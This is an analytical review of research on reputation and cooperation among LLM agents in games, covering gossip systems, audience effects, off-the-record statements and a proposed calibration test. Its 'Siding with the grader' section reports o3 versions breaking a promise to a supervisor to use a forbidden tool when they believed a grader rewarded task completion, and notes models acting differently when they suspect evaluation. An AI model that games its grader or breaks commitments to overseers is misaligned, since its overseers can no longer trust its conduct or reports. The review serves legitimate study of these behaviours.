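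Shi and colleagues think Llama treats an announcement as a commitment to coordinate around, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. If the other four agents always ordered expensive, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered cheap about 31% of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% among Claude agents. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements, so they mostly promised to order cheap. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they mostly said they would order expensive. If Llama took announcements at face value, it should have ordered cheap more often with the GPT-5.2 agents, but it did so more often with the Claude agents.

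The trust ratings suggest another explanation. Llama's average rating of the Claude agents rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the later ones, even as they left it to pay for their dinners. Llama may have been rewarding them for keeping their word without considering what they had promised. The rating scale makes this mistake easy, because its top score is for a player who "reliably follows through" and its bottom score is for one who will "defect/lie", with no obvious score for a player who defects and says so in advance.

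Mixed groups can also produce large gaps in scores without any agent exploiting another. In the bar game, one Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged 8.55 points while the Llamas averaged about 0. The Llamas stayed at home, so Claude had the bar to itself and its attendance cost them no points.

### Talking in public and in private

If an audience makes promises more believable, groups should cooperate more when they can talk in public than when they can talk only in private. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions. Five copies of the same model each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60% and was then split equally, so a contributor got back only 0.32 of each token it put in. The experiment covered six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3. It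 counted an agent as cooperating if it contributed anything at all, so the average contributions in the table are more informative.

| Messages allowed | Agents contributing something | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9 |
| Private only | 70% | 9.5 |
| Public only | 92% | 14.5 |
| Both | 92% | 14.7 |

Audience cost theory predicts this order, but audience costs probably don't explain it. In the versions of this game with a manager, only the manager sees what each agent contributed, and the others see just the total. If the same rule applied without a manager, nobody could tell who had broken a public promise, so nobody could hold it against them later.

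A simpler explanation is that a public message reaches four agents and a private one reaches only one. Agents that are willing to contribute if others do can learn of each other's willingness much faster when every message reaches the whole group. An experimenter could separate reach from publicity by letting agents send the same private message to each of the others. If cooperation then rose to 92%, publicity would have had no effect beyond its wider reach.

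The results for single models are also very noisy. Seyedin and colleagues ran the version without messages twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one batch and 56% in the other, while DeepSeek V3 went from 64% to 97%. Gemini's rate fell from 56% to 32% with private messages, which they suggest shows that private talk can be worse than silence, but that drop is smaller than the difference between its two batches without messages. The six-model average was much steadier, at 63% and 59%, so the large rise with public messages is probably real, though the 11-point rise with private messages is less certain.

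Private promises were unreliable in a later part of the study, where agents elected a manager and could offer each other rewards for votes. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from start to finish, 18% were fulfilled, 39% were broken by voters, and 33% were broken by managers. This fits the theory, since only one other agent knows about a private deal, but the study did not compare private deals with public ones.

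### What a manager adds

The manager could also punish other agents by spending up to ten tokens a round, and each token spent took three away from the agent punished. An agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them gains 13.6, so a manager can make free-riding unprofitable by spending five tokens to take away 15. At five tokens each, the budget covers only two free riders a round. The tokens also come out of the manager's own earnings, so a selfish manager would rather leave the punishment to someone else.

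Most of the improvement in cooperation that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to a manager comes from letting agents send messages. Grok cooperated 16% of the time with neither, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both. Qwen Plus cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone and between 56% and 76% when a manager was added.

The evidence that a manager helps is stronger in groups where one model managed four workers of another model. Qwen workers in these groups contributed in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on which model managed them. The managers recorded no punishments or rewards, so the threat of punishment may have been enough, but with two runs per pairing this is only suggestive.

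Qwen broke about 21% of its promises when everyone could see whom the manager punished and about 22% when even the target didn't learn who had punished it. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none in the first condition and between 2% and 4.3% in the second. The whole group learns who has misbehaved when punishment is public, so a small rise in broken promises without it makes sense. But Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and warn against relying on differences of a few percentage points.

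### Fifty games with the same players

Agents in these experiments mostly could not choose whom to play with. In *The Resistance: Avalon*, a party game about hidden loyalties, choosing partners is the main decision. Three good players try to complete missions, and two evil players, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and evil players on the team can secretly make the mission fail.

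Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five GPT-5.1 agents play this game 50 times in a row. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote notes on the others that it could read in later games. The agents referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. By game 20, their notes contained the most positive words about the players named Alice and Diana and the fewest about Bob and Eve. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana together joined 150 approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve joined. Not counting the times leaders picked themselves, the difference was 38%.

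These agents clearly tracked each other's past behavior, but it's not clear that they should have. The program assigned roles at random before every game, and all five players ran on the same model, so Alice's being good in the last game is no evidence that she is good in this one. A record could still help agents read a player's habits, since the notes often called Bob "straightforward" after games he played as good and never after games he played as evil. But agents who generally prefer to have Alice on a team give her record too much weight. In game 35, the agent playing Bob warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap".

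The names or the speaking order, rather than the notes, may also explain the difference in team selection. Both stayed the same throughout, so if GPT-5.1 tends to pick the first name on a list, Alice would get more invitations whatever her record. Swapping the names halfway through would have tested this.

Evil agents also built trust in order to exploit it. When Ellawela gave the model more time to reason, evil players let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games. With little reasoning, they did this in 27 of 76 comparable games and in none of another six. The prompt told evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy, so the result is better evidence of their skill at building a false reputation than of their inclination to build one.

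### How models judge someone who refuses to help

Tracking reputations also requires a rule for judging what people do. The hard case is refusing to help a known cheat, which lowers a person's reputation under image scoring but not under more forgiving rules.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Each donor either helped or refused to help a recipient with a good or bad reputation. Almost all the models judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing is bad. They disagreed when the recipient had a bad reputation, a case in which there are four consistent ways to judge the donor.

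| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 people who all judge by the same norm, share the same opinion of everyone, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Helping gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up. Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad person becomes bad too, whatever they do. Stern judging does best because people gain reputation by punishing cheats and lose it if they keep helping them.

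Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. So most of the models approve of helping a cheat, and many give no clear answer on whether refusing to help one is acceptable.

A lenient norm can be an advantage when people don't share their opinions. Under stern judging, if you think a recipient is bad and I think they're good, we'll disagree about whether a donor was right to refuse them. We'll then disagree about how to treat that donor, and the disagreements multiply. When Pires and colleagues let each person hold private opinions, cooperation dropped to almost nothing under Llama 3.3's norm but held up moderately well under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring.

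Groups are harder to judge, since a contribution to a shared pool benefits everyone in the group, including any cheats. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, worked out which norms keep cooperation stable in groups of three. The 128 norms that did especially well all follow the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both of the others are in good standing, and a good player may withhold if exactly one of them is bad. Withholding only when both are bad would let a single free rider profit at the others' expense.

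GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't judge by this rule. Given only the game and the players' reputations, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in nearly every situation, which is close to image scoring. When Wei and colleagues told them that the aim was a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riders, they became more willing to approve of withholding if both other players had bad reputations. If only one did, they still approved of withholding in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues call current models "overly forgiving" as judges of reputation.

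They are too forgiving by the standard of that theory, which assumes that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. But strictness has risks even under that assumption. Under 12 of the 128 norms, a population can get stuck when too many people have bad reputations, because those people have almost no way to recover their standing. Occasionally forgiving people who don't deserve it helps the population escape.

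Models also seem stricter as players than as judges. Agents in *CoopEval* usually defected against partners who had just defected, although most of these agents ran on different models from those tested as judges and were told to maximize their own points. If agents punish defectors this way and onlookers use image scoring, which counts any defection against an agent regardless of the reason, the onlookers will punish agents for punishing defectors.

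### RepuNet

Some researchers have built scorekeeping into the agents' surroundings instead of waiting for it to emerge. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, designed a system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some with selfish personalities and some with public-spirited ones. It works like this:

1. Two agents meet and play a game.
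2. Each writes a short verdict on the other, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates it after later meetings.
3. Each also writes down how it thinks others see it.
4. Each decides whether to stay connected to the other for future games.
5. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner can gossip about it to a third agent, which updates its own verdict and may cut its own connection.

An agent that cheats in this system loses partners and the chance to earn anything from cooperating with them. Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program and an investment game. The table shows how often agents cooperated over the last five rounds.

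| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no written reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the effect came from the written reputations, and gossip added only two to four points. This makes sense in a group of 20 that meets repeatedly, because agents soon learn about one another firsthand.

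It's harder to say which part of the reputation system mattered. Step 3 makes every agent think after each game about how it looks to others. That could increase cooperation even if no agent acted on a verdict or cut a connection. Ren and colleagues removed the reputations as a whole, so their results can't separate the effect of being judged from the effect of being regularly reminded of it.

They also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, whereas they think people prefer to share bad news. But about 85% of the agents were taking part in the program by the end, so there was mostly good news to share, and the agents may have been reporting it accurately.

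### ALIGN

Gossip matters much more when no two agents meet twice, as in the donor game of Zhu and colleagues, where reasoning models cooperated only when they could gossip. The study used a system called the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN). In each round, only the recipient sees what the donor does. The recipient then picks a tone and writes a message about the donor to a permanent public log. When that donor later needs help, its new partner reads the log, considers its own past experience, writes down its reflections and decides whether to give.

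The donor's prompt describes all this beforehand. A section headed "Accountability Notice" states that the recipient will publish a message visible to all future agents. The prompt also states that the game will go on indefinitely, although the scores show that each agent acted as a donor only four times.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation whenever the weight agents give the next round is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit. The same condition applies when every agent can see everything that happens.

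In ALIGN, agents pay nothing to punish at either stage. A witness can criticize for free, and an agent that refuses to help a known cheat keeps what it would have spent on helping. The managers in Seyedin's experiment, by contrast, had to pay for every punishment. The reasoning models in ALIGN made use of the free criticism and mostly criticized donors who had refused to help. The chat models more often described the refusal in neutral terms, which gives later donors less of a signal to respond to it.

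But because the recipient writes the report, a cheat that someone has justly refused to help gets to write its punisher's public record. Readers who judge by image scoring would then turn against the punisher. If the report is a written message, they can avoid this by looking up who wrote it and what others have written about that agent. This may partly explain why several models cooperated more when reports were messages than when they were a bare 1 or 0, even when the prompt explained what the numbers meant.

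Zhu and colleagues also tested the system against agents designed to abuse it. When one agent always defected and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because they compared the accusations with their own experience and learned to discount them.

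## Whether a visible audience prompts reputational reasoning or something else

An agent that behaves better in public than in private may be trying to impress its future partners, which is reputational reasoning. It may also behave this way without reasoning about its reputation, because it is deferring to someone in the conversation, doing what it guesses the experimenter wants, or imitating its training data, in which people who know that others are watching probably write more carefully.

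Audiences differ in what they can do. *Future partners* will deal with the agent again and can treat it better or worse. *Bystanders* can only watch, like the observers in Manna and Stringhi's charity experiment. *Evaluators* judge the behavior itself. They include experimenters, safety testers and the automated *graders* that score a model's answers during training. When only bystanders are watching, q, the chance that someone later responds to the agent's act, is zero, so a selfish agent should ignore them. Evaluators don't change its points in the game either, but training favors answers that graders score highly, so a model may have learned to please them.

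Experimenters often introduce several of these audiences at once. Jung and colleagues' public notice mentioned a recording, which suggests an evaluator, and future opponents, who are possible partners. Its scoring rule also suggested which choice the experimenter approves of. These three cues were always present or absent together, so any of them could explain the reasoning models' 12-point gap.

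Some models seem to respond to onlookers who can't repay them. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models split money more generously when told that a third party would observe the choice.

### Statements on and off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss a decision at work. In one scenario, a junior and a senior academic decide whether to submit a paper now or wait for more experiments. In another, a manager and a senior leader discuss a promotion. In a third, a policy director and the chair of a coalition discuss whether to endorse a climate bill. The roles pull the two agents towards different answers, but no prompt told them to agree, persuade or win.

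Each discussion lasted five rounds. On every turn, an agent gave its position first off the record and then in public, and filled in a survey each time. It had the same role and discussion history both times. According to the prompt, the other participant would never see the off-the-record answers. Only the public statement went into later prompts.

The agents' background facts also varied. In some discussions, the junior agent had a reason to side with the senior one, who had done it a favor or would soon make a decision about it. For example, the senior academic had once praised the junior academic's rigor in front of important researchers, or would soon lead the committee deciding on the junior academic's tenure. In other discussions, the background gave the junior agent more reason to hold to its own view. In a baseline, the agents had only their roles. Across ten models, there were 750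 discussions.

The junior agent's public and off-the-record positions conflicted on 3% of turns in the baseline and 40% when it had a reason to side with the other agent. They conflicted on only 0.5% when the background supported the junior agent's own view, so extra social detail doesn't by itself cause conflicts.

The explanations changed too. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues removed the stated positions and had a separate language model judge whether the remaining texts supported or contradicted each other. Contradictions rose from 2% in the baseline to 19%. Similarity in meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.66, on a measure where identical texts score 1. In the surveys, agents acknowledged more professional pressure off the record than in public.

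When the models had a reason to side with the other participant, Gemini 3.1 Pro's two positions conflicted on more than 90% of turns, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### A past favor or a coming decision

If the junior agents were protecting their reputations, they should have conceded more in public when the listener was about to decide something important about them than when the listener had only done them a favor. Averaging the published results over the ten models gives this comparison.

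| What the junior agent knew | Agreed with the listener in public | Agreed off the record | The two positions conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles only | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| The listener once did it a favor, or funding followed its support | 44% | 13% | 46% |
| The listener will help decide on its tenure, promotion or funding | 53% | 23% | 34% |

The coming decision raised public agreement by about nine points compared with the past favor, but it raised off-the-record agreement by about as much, so the gap between public and off-the-record agreement stayed at around 30 points. Most of the increase in public agreement already appeared with the past favor, when the prompt included no promise of anything further. That looks more like gratitude or deference than an attempt to build a reputation.

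A prompt that describes only past favors isn't a clean test, because people who have done one favor may do another. In the climate scenario, the agent's organization had backed the chair in an earlier campaign and then received funding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated reason for its public support was to "maintain access to future coalition funding allocations", which is reputational reasoning even though the prompt described only the past. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's explanation described a vote for a former sponsor's candidate as "based purely on personal loyalty".

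The rate of conflict also doesn't show which way the positions differed. When a decision was still to come, nearly all the conflicts in most models were cases where the agent agreed in public and disagreed off the record. DeepSeek V3.2 instead agreed more often off the record (27% of turns) than in public (11%). In one tenure discussion, it cited the senior academic's influence over tenure as a reason for its "actual view", but the senior academic couldn't see that view, so the concession couldn't win their support. An experimenter who looked only at the size of the gap would count it as evidence of concern for reputation.

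The tenure version involves reputation, since the listener will use the agent's conduct now to judge how it behaves in general. However, this reputation is with one person who will make one decision, rather than with a series of partners. The versions with a past favor may not involve reputation. Since none of the scenarios has payoffs, the experiment can't show whether the agents conceded too much or too little.

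### Where the two positions may come from

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record answers as a second kind of output to compare with the first, not as what a model really believes. They use words like "strategic" to describe patterns in the text, without claiming that models have humanlike motives. They also note that the scenarios are much simpler than real workplaces.

Caution is also warranted because the promise of confidentiality covered the other participant but not the researchers, so an agent answering off the record still had a possible evaluator. In addition, "off the record" usually comes before an admission in journalism and fiction. A model trained on many such scenes might produce an admission because one usually follows the phrase. The phrase can't explain the whole effect, since it also appeared in the baseline, where the positions rarely conflicted.

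The prompts also supplied much of the conflict. In the promotion scenario, the manager's role description includes the view the manager would take "if the decision were based purely on documented evidence". The climate scenario has a similar line. This wording implies that the decision might depend on something else, which the added background then provides. A model could produce both positions by repeating one part of its prompt off the record and acting on another part in public, much as the leaders in Payne's crisis games echoed their instructions.

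A mention of reputation wasn't enough to make agents give way in public when the prompt gave them reputational reasons on both sides, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. In the promotion and climate scenarios, one of the backgrounds supporting the junior agent's own view warned that open opposition could damage the agent's standing, but also that people might blame the agent if the candidate or the bill later failed. With backgrounds that supported the agent's view, the positions conflicted on under 1% of turns across all three scenarios.

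### Writing style under observation

Telling a model it has an audience may also change how it writes, whether or not it changes what the model chooses. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates about whether AI is conscious, each among four copies of GPT-5.2. They varied only the information about observers in the agents' prompts.

The main measure was how much the ratio of different words to total words rose between the first and last rounds.

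| What the agents were told | Rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is evaluating you, with no humans watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your intended audience but aren't monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

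The title overstates these results. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in word variety was between agents told that researchers were evaluating them and agents told that researchers were merely their audience. Agents told that researchers were evaluating them didn't differ significantly from agents told that nobody was watching. The AI auditor condition didn't differ significantly from any other, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human observers affect the model more than an AI auditor does.

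Message length gave a clearer result. Agents with an intended audience wrote significantly longer messages than all other agents, though only by about 3%. This suggests that GPT-5.2 distinguishes between readers and evaluators, which is a good reason not to treat "being watched" as one condition.

Even these results call for caution. Shorter texts tend to have a higher proportion of distinct words because they repeat fewer, so a change in message length during a debate could affect the main measure. The paper also reports rerunning four of the conditions, and every average matched the first run to within half a point. With 20 debates per condition and this much variation between debates, independent runs would normally differ by a point or two, so the match is too close to be reassuring.

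No condition had future partners, and the agents had nothing to gain or lose. A model that worded its answers more carefully for an evaluator might still betray a partner in front of that evaluator. The experiment can show that a notice about observers affects style, which makes imitation a plausible explanation for changes in what agents write about their choices, but it doesn't show that imitation changes the choices themselves.

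### Siding with the grader

There is better evidence that evaluators can affect models' choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether models are *reward-seeking*, meaning that they do what they think a grader rewards when a user or developer wants something else.

The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model may suspect that such a statement is a test. For one experiment, they generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

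Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which they needed to finish a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results for early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
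|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke this promise about as often before it received either set of documents. It became honest mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

The late version broke its promise when the grader seemed to favor something else, even though the supervisor had heard the promise. A similar effect could distort an experiment on reputation. An agent that keeps its promises to other players may be treating the experimenter as its grader and paying little attention to the players. These rates don't apply to the o3 that people used, because the versions tested had no safety training. Nobody has tried the method on a game with future partners.

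Højmark and colleagues found that describing only one authority's preferences gave misleading results. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents stating that European law required a particular coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must want to comply with the law. They therefore described two authorities with conflicting preferences, so that the model had to choose between them. On short coding tasks, this method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

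Experiments with a public score have the same weakness. An agent told that cooperation raises its score may infer that its user wants cooperation, and cooperate for the user's sake. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to design a task in which the user and future partners want different things.

The Alignment Forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that models sometimes take harmful actions after reasoning that a scenario is simulated. A model that recognizes a war game as a game might escalate more freely, while one that thinks someone is testing its honesty might keep every promise. Awareness of being tested could therefore make reputation seem more or less important to the model than it is.

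### What stated reasons can show

Agents often give reputation as their reason, sometimes very directly. In the promotion scenario, an agent wrote, off the record, that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". This shows that the model connected the sponsor to the vote, but it may have picked up that reason from its prompt and attached it to a choice it would have made anyway.

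The absence of a stated reason is even weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues found that their two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Perrault and Wilder found that when the prompt told models they were in a test, the models mentioned it in fewer than half of their responses. They treat the rate of such mentions as a minimum estimate of awareness.

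To test whether reputation affects an agent's choices, an experimenter can change a fact the agent cites and see whether the choices change. If an agent cites a tenure decision, for example, the experimenter can move that decision to a different committee and run the discussion again. This is more informative than counting the reasons that mention reputation, because the count will include reasons that had no effect on the choice and miss motives that the model never wrote down.

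A change in behavior alone doesn't identify the motive. Moving the decision also makes the listener less powerful, so an agent that defers to powerful people would concede less too. The agent's stated reasons can suggest explanations like this, which the next comparison can rule out.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Each rival explanation predicts something different from reputational reasoning if the experimenter changes the right detail.

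| Rival explanation | What to compare | If the agent cares about future partners | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to someone present | The same high-status listener, who either will or won't deal with the agent again | It concedes less when they won't meet again | It concedes equally often |
| A response to any onlooker | Private choices, and choices seen by people who can never meet the agent or talk to anyone who will | It makes the same choices in both | It behaves better when seen |
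| A guess about what the experimenter wants | Future partners who reward cooperation, and future partners who reward toughness | It follows the partners' preferences | It keeps doing what seems most praiseworthy |
| Imitation of people under observation | Identical public notices, except that one gives ten future partners and the other gives none | Its choices change with the number | Its tone and choices stay about the same |

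The powerless audience is probably the most useful of these, because it observes the agent but can't affect it later. If the agent still behaves better, reputation can't explain the improvement, unless the agent doubts that the audience is powerless. The experimenter can check for this by asking the agent, in separate runs, whether the audience could affect it later. Like other stated reasons, the answer may not reflect what drove the agent's behavior, but it might reveal that the agent misread the prompt.

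Gao and Raffo compared fixed partners with shuffled ones, which comes close to testing whether the prospect of meeting again matters, but their two prompts also differed in whether they included the history of play.

Experiments like these also need a prompt that doesn't mention observation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling a model nobody is watching is different from never raising the subject. In Jung and colleagues' private trials, an agent could easily take the promise of anonymity as a hint that it can get away with defecting. Their control trials included the same promise of anonymity by default, so they can't show how the agents would have behaved without it. If agents given no notice cooperated as much as they did in public, the gap between public and private trials would come from the promise of anonymity rather than the audience.

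## What calibrated reputational reasoning would look like and how to test for it

If an agent behaves better in public because it cares how future partners will treat it, whether it cares too much depends on what those partners will do. A test of calibration therefore has to fix the partners' behavior, tell the agent about it, and compare the agent's choices with the value of its reputation under the formula, qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

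### Being seen and being punished

A test should vary the two parts of q separately. These are v, the chance that later partners learn of a defection, and a, the chance that they act on it once they know, so q = v × a. Publishing a record raises v, but this barely raises q if a is close to zero.

This seems to have happened in one version of Erlei and Meub's market, where buyers could verify which treatment they had received. In theory, verification makes sellers honest because buyers can tell from the prices which treatment earns a seller more, and avoid sellers with a reason to cheat. The GPT-5.1 buyers still chose by price, so the market did no better than one without verification.

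False reports also lower the value of a reputation. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) deals with marketplaces where the platform sees only noisy, biased complaints about sellers. Suppose 60% of cheated buyers complain, and any complaint makes later buyers defect for good. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and δ = 0.8, cheating once reduces a seller's expected future payoff by 4.8 points. If 20% of honestly treated buyers complain too, the reduction is only about 1.8, because honesty protects the seller less and the good reputation probably wouldn't have lasted anyway. Cheating gains the seller 2 points immediately, so it becomes worthwhile once the false complaints are included.

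A calibrated agent should care more about its reputation as v, a, δ or the stakes of later rounds increase. It shouldn't care at all if v or a is zero, if it knows the round is the last, or if its audience will never deal with it again or talk to anyone who will. Its choices, however, should change abruptly. An agent that cares only about points should switch from defecting to cooperating when its reputation becomes worth more than the 2 points it would gain by defecting. One that also cares about its partner will switch sooner, but its switching point should still depend on the same quantities.

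### A grid with known answers

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports a test like this for a choice that doesn't involve reputation. An agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a danger hidden in another agent's task. Its partners are scripted so that the team succeeds if the agent uncovers the danger and fails otherwise. Success is worth 1 in total, and the agent gets a stated share of it. With a fee of 0.10, an agent maximizing its own reward should help if its share is above 45%.

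Three of the five models in this test switched close to the right point. Across nine fees, GPT-5.6 Sol's switching point was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, Nemotron-3 Ultra's by 2.4 and Claude Opus 4.8's by 3. So some current models can find a threshold when the prompt states all the payoffs and the agent receives them immediately. It's less clear whether they can when the payoff depends on how strangers will treat them several rounds later.

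A reputation test could use the same design. Scripted partners start by cooperating. If the agent defects, they find out with probability v, and if they do, they defect against it for the rest of the game with probability a. The prompt gives the agent v, a and δ, and a random draw decides when the game ends. The values in each cell of the grid determine what a good reputation is worth and therefore what the agent should do.

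| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | 0, defect | 0, defect | 0, defect | 0, defect |
| δ = 0.5 | 0.2, defect | 0.6, defect | 1.2, defect | 1.8, defect |
| δ = 0.7 | 0.5, defect | 1.4, defect | 2.8, cooperate | 4.2, cooperate |
| δ = 0.8 | 0.8, defect | 2.4, cooperate | 4.8, cooperate | 7.2, cooperate |
| δ = 0.9 | 1.8, defect | 5.4, cooperate | 10.8, cooperate | 16.2, cooperate |

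The test should present each value of q in more than one form. A q of 0.3 could mean that 30% of defections are discovered and all of those draw a response, or that all are discovered and 30% draw a response. A calibrated agent treats both cases the same, while an agent that mostly reacts to being seen will cooperate more in the second.

Unless the agent is told δ, there is no right answer to compare its behavior with. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake of this kind in its first version, which judged cooperation by the standard of a game with a known end even though the models did not know when their game would end.

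Telling the agent how its partners will respond also helps. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) placed a model among five scripted players in a game where the group has to collect enough money to avoid a likely loss. A program found the best response to each script by trying all 59,049 sequences of moves the model could make. But the model didn't know that its partners followed scripts, so a bad choice could reflect a wrong guess about them. Disclosing the scripts would rule out that explanation for a defection.

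An agent might pass the test by remembering that cooperation is wise when δ is high, so the experimenter should also vary the payoffs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates the lowest δ that supports cooperation in several games, and gets 0.4 for one and about 0.16 for another. In the grid, lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 halves the gain from defecting, so at δ = 0.8 the agent should start cooperating at q = 0.125 instead of 0.25.

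Raising the stakes of later rounds should have a similar effect. If those rounds count triple, a q of 0.1 at δ = 0.8 makes a reputation worth 2.4 points instead of 0.8, and the agent should cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect the agent's choice, but it can change how real models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that when payoffs were fractions below one, Gemini and Claude cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative, and that the effect reversed with larger payoffs. A test that varies the stakes of later rounds therefore needs a control that multiplies all payoffs equally.

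If an agent fails, the experimenter can tell it the result of the calculation, for example that defecting will lose it 4.8 points later on average. If the agent then chooses correctly, it was willing to protect its reputation but hadn't worked out what that reputation was worth. Qwen3 similarly did better after a one-sentence reminder about later rounds.

### Three invented agents

Three made-up agents illustrate what the grid can distinguish. The first always cooperates. The second cooperates 50% of the time in private and 12 percentage points more often whenever someone might see it, like the reasoning models of Jung and colleagues. The third cooperates 5% of the time in private or when its reputation is worth less than 1.5, 50% of the time when its reputation is worth between 1.5 and 2.5, and 95% of the time when it is worth more.

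| Invented agent | Gap in a known last round | Gap at δ = 0.9, q = 0.9 | Points lost per decision, whole grid | Points lost without the δ = 0.9 row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Adds 12 points when watched | 12 | 12 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| Switches near the threshold | 0 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Each gap is the difference between public and private cooperation, in percentage points. The last two columns compare each agent's public choices with the best choice in each cell.

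The second agent overweights reputation in some cases and underweights it in others. It cooperates more in front of an audience in the last round, when a reputation is worth nothing, but still defects 38% of the time when a reputation is worth 16.2 points. If real models behave like this, an experiment with low stakes will find that they care too much about reputation and one with high stakes will find that they care too little, so neither result will hold in general.

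Points lost are a poor measure by themselves. The agent that always cooperates never responds to anything, yet it does better on the whole grid than the agent that adds 12 points. It does worse when the δ = 0.9 row is excluded. We can identify the third agent as calibrated because its gap appears in the right cells.

Averages can also hide how behavior changes over time. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), eight of eleven models contributed close to what people did in the first round of a public goods game, but none was still close by the final round. Tests also need to cover cells farther from the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 15% of Malenfant's decisions just below the threshold but in 46% of all those below it, so it must have helped more often farther below it, where helping was a worse deal.

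The test needs many runs. With 100 public and 100 private runs per cell, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so a 12-point gap could easily be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) come close to testing one column of the grid in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They used the same payoffs and told each model the chance that its match would end after each round. Each model met the same partner throughout a match, and many partners were simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Cooperation is worthwhile above δ = 0.5 against a partner that always retaliates.

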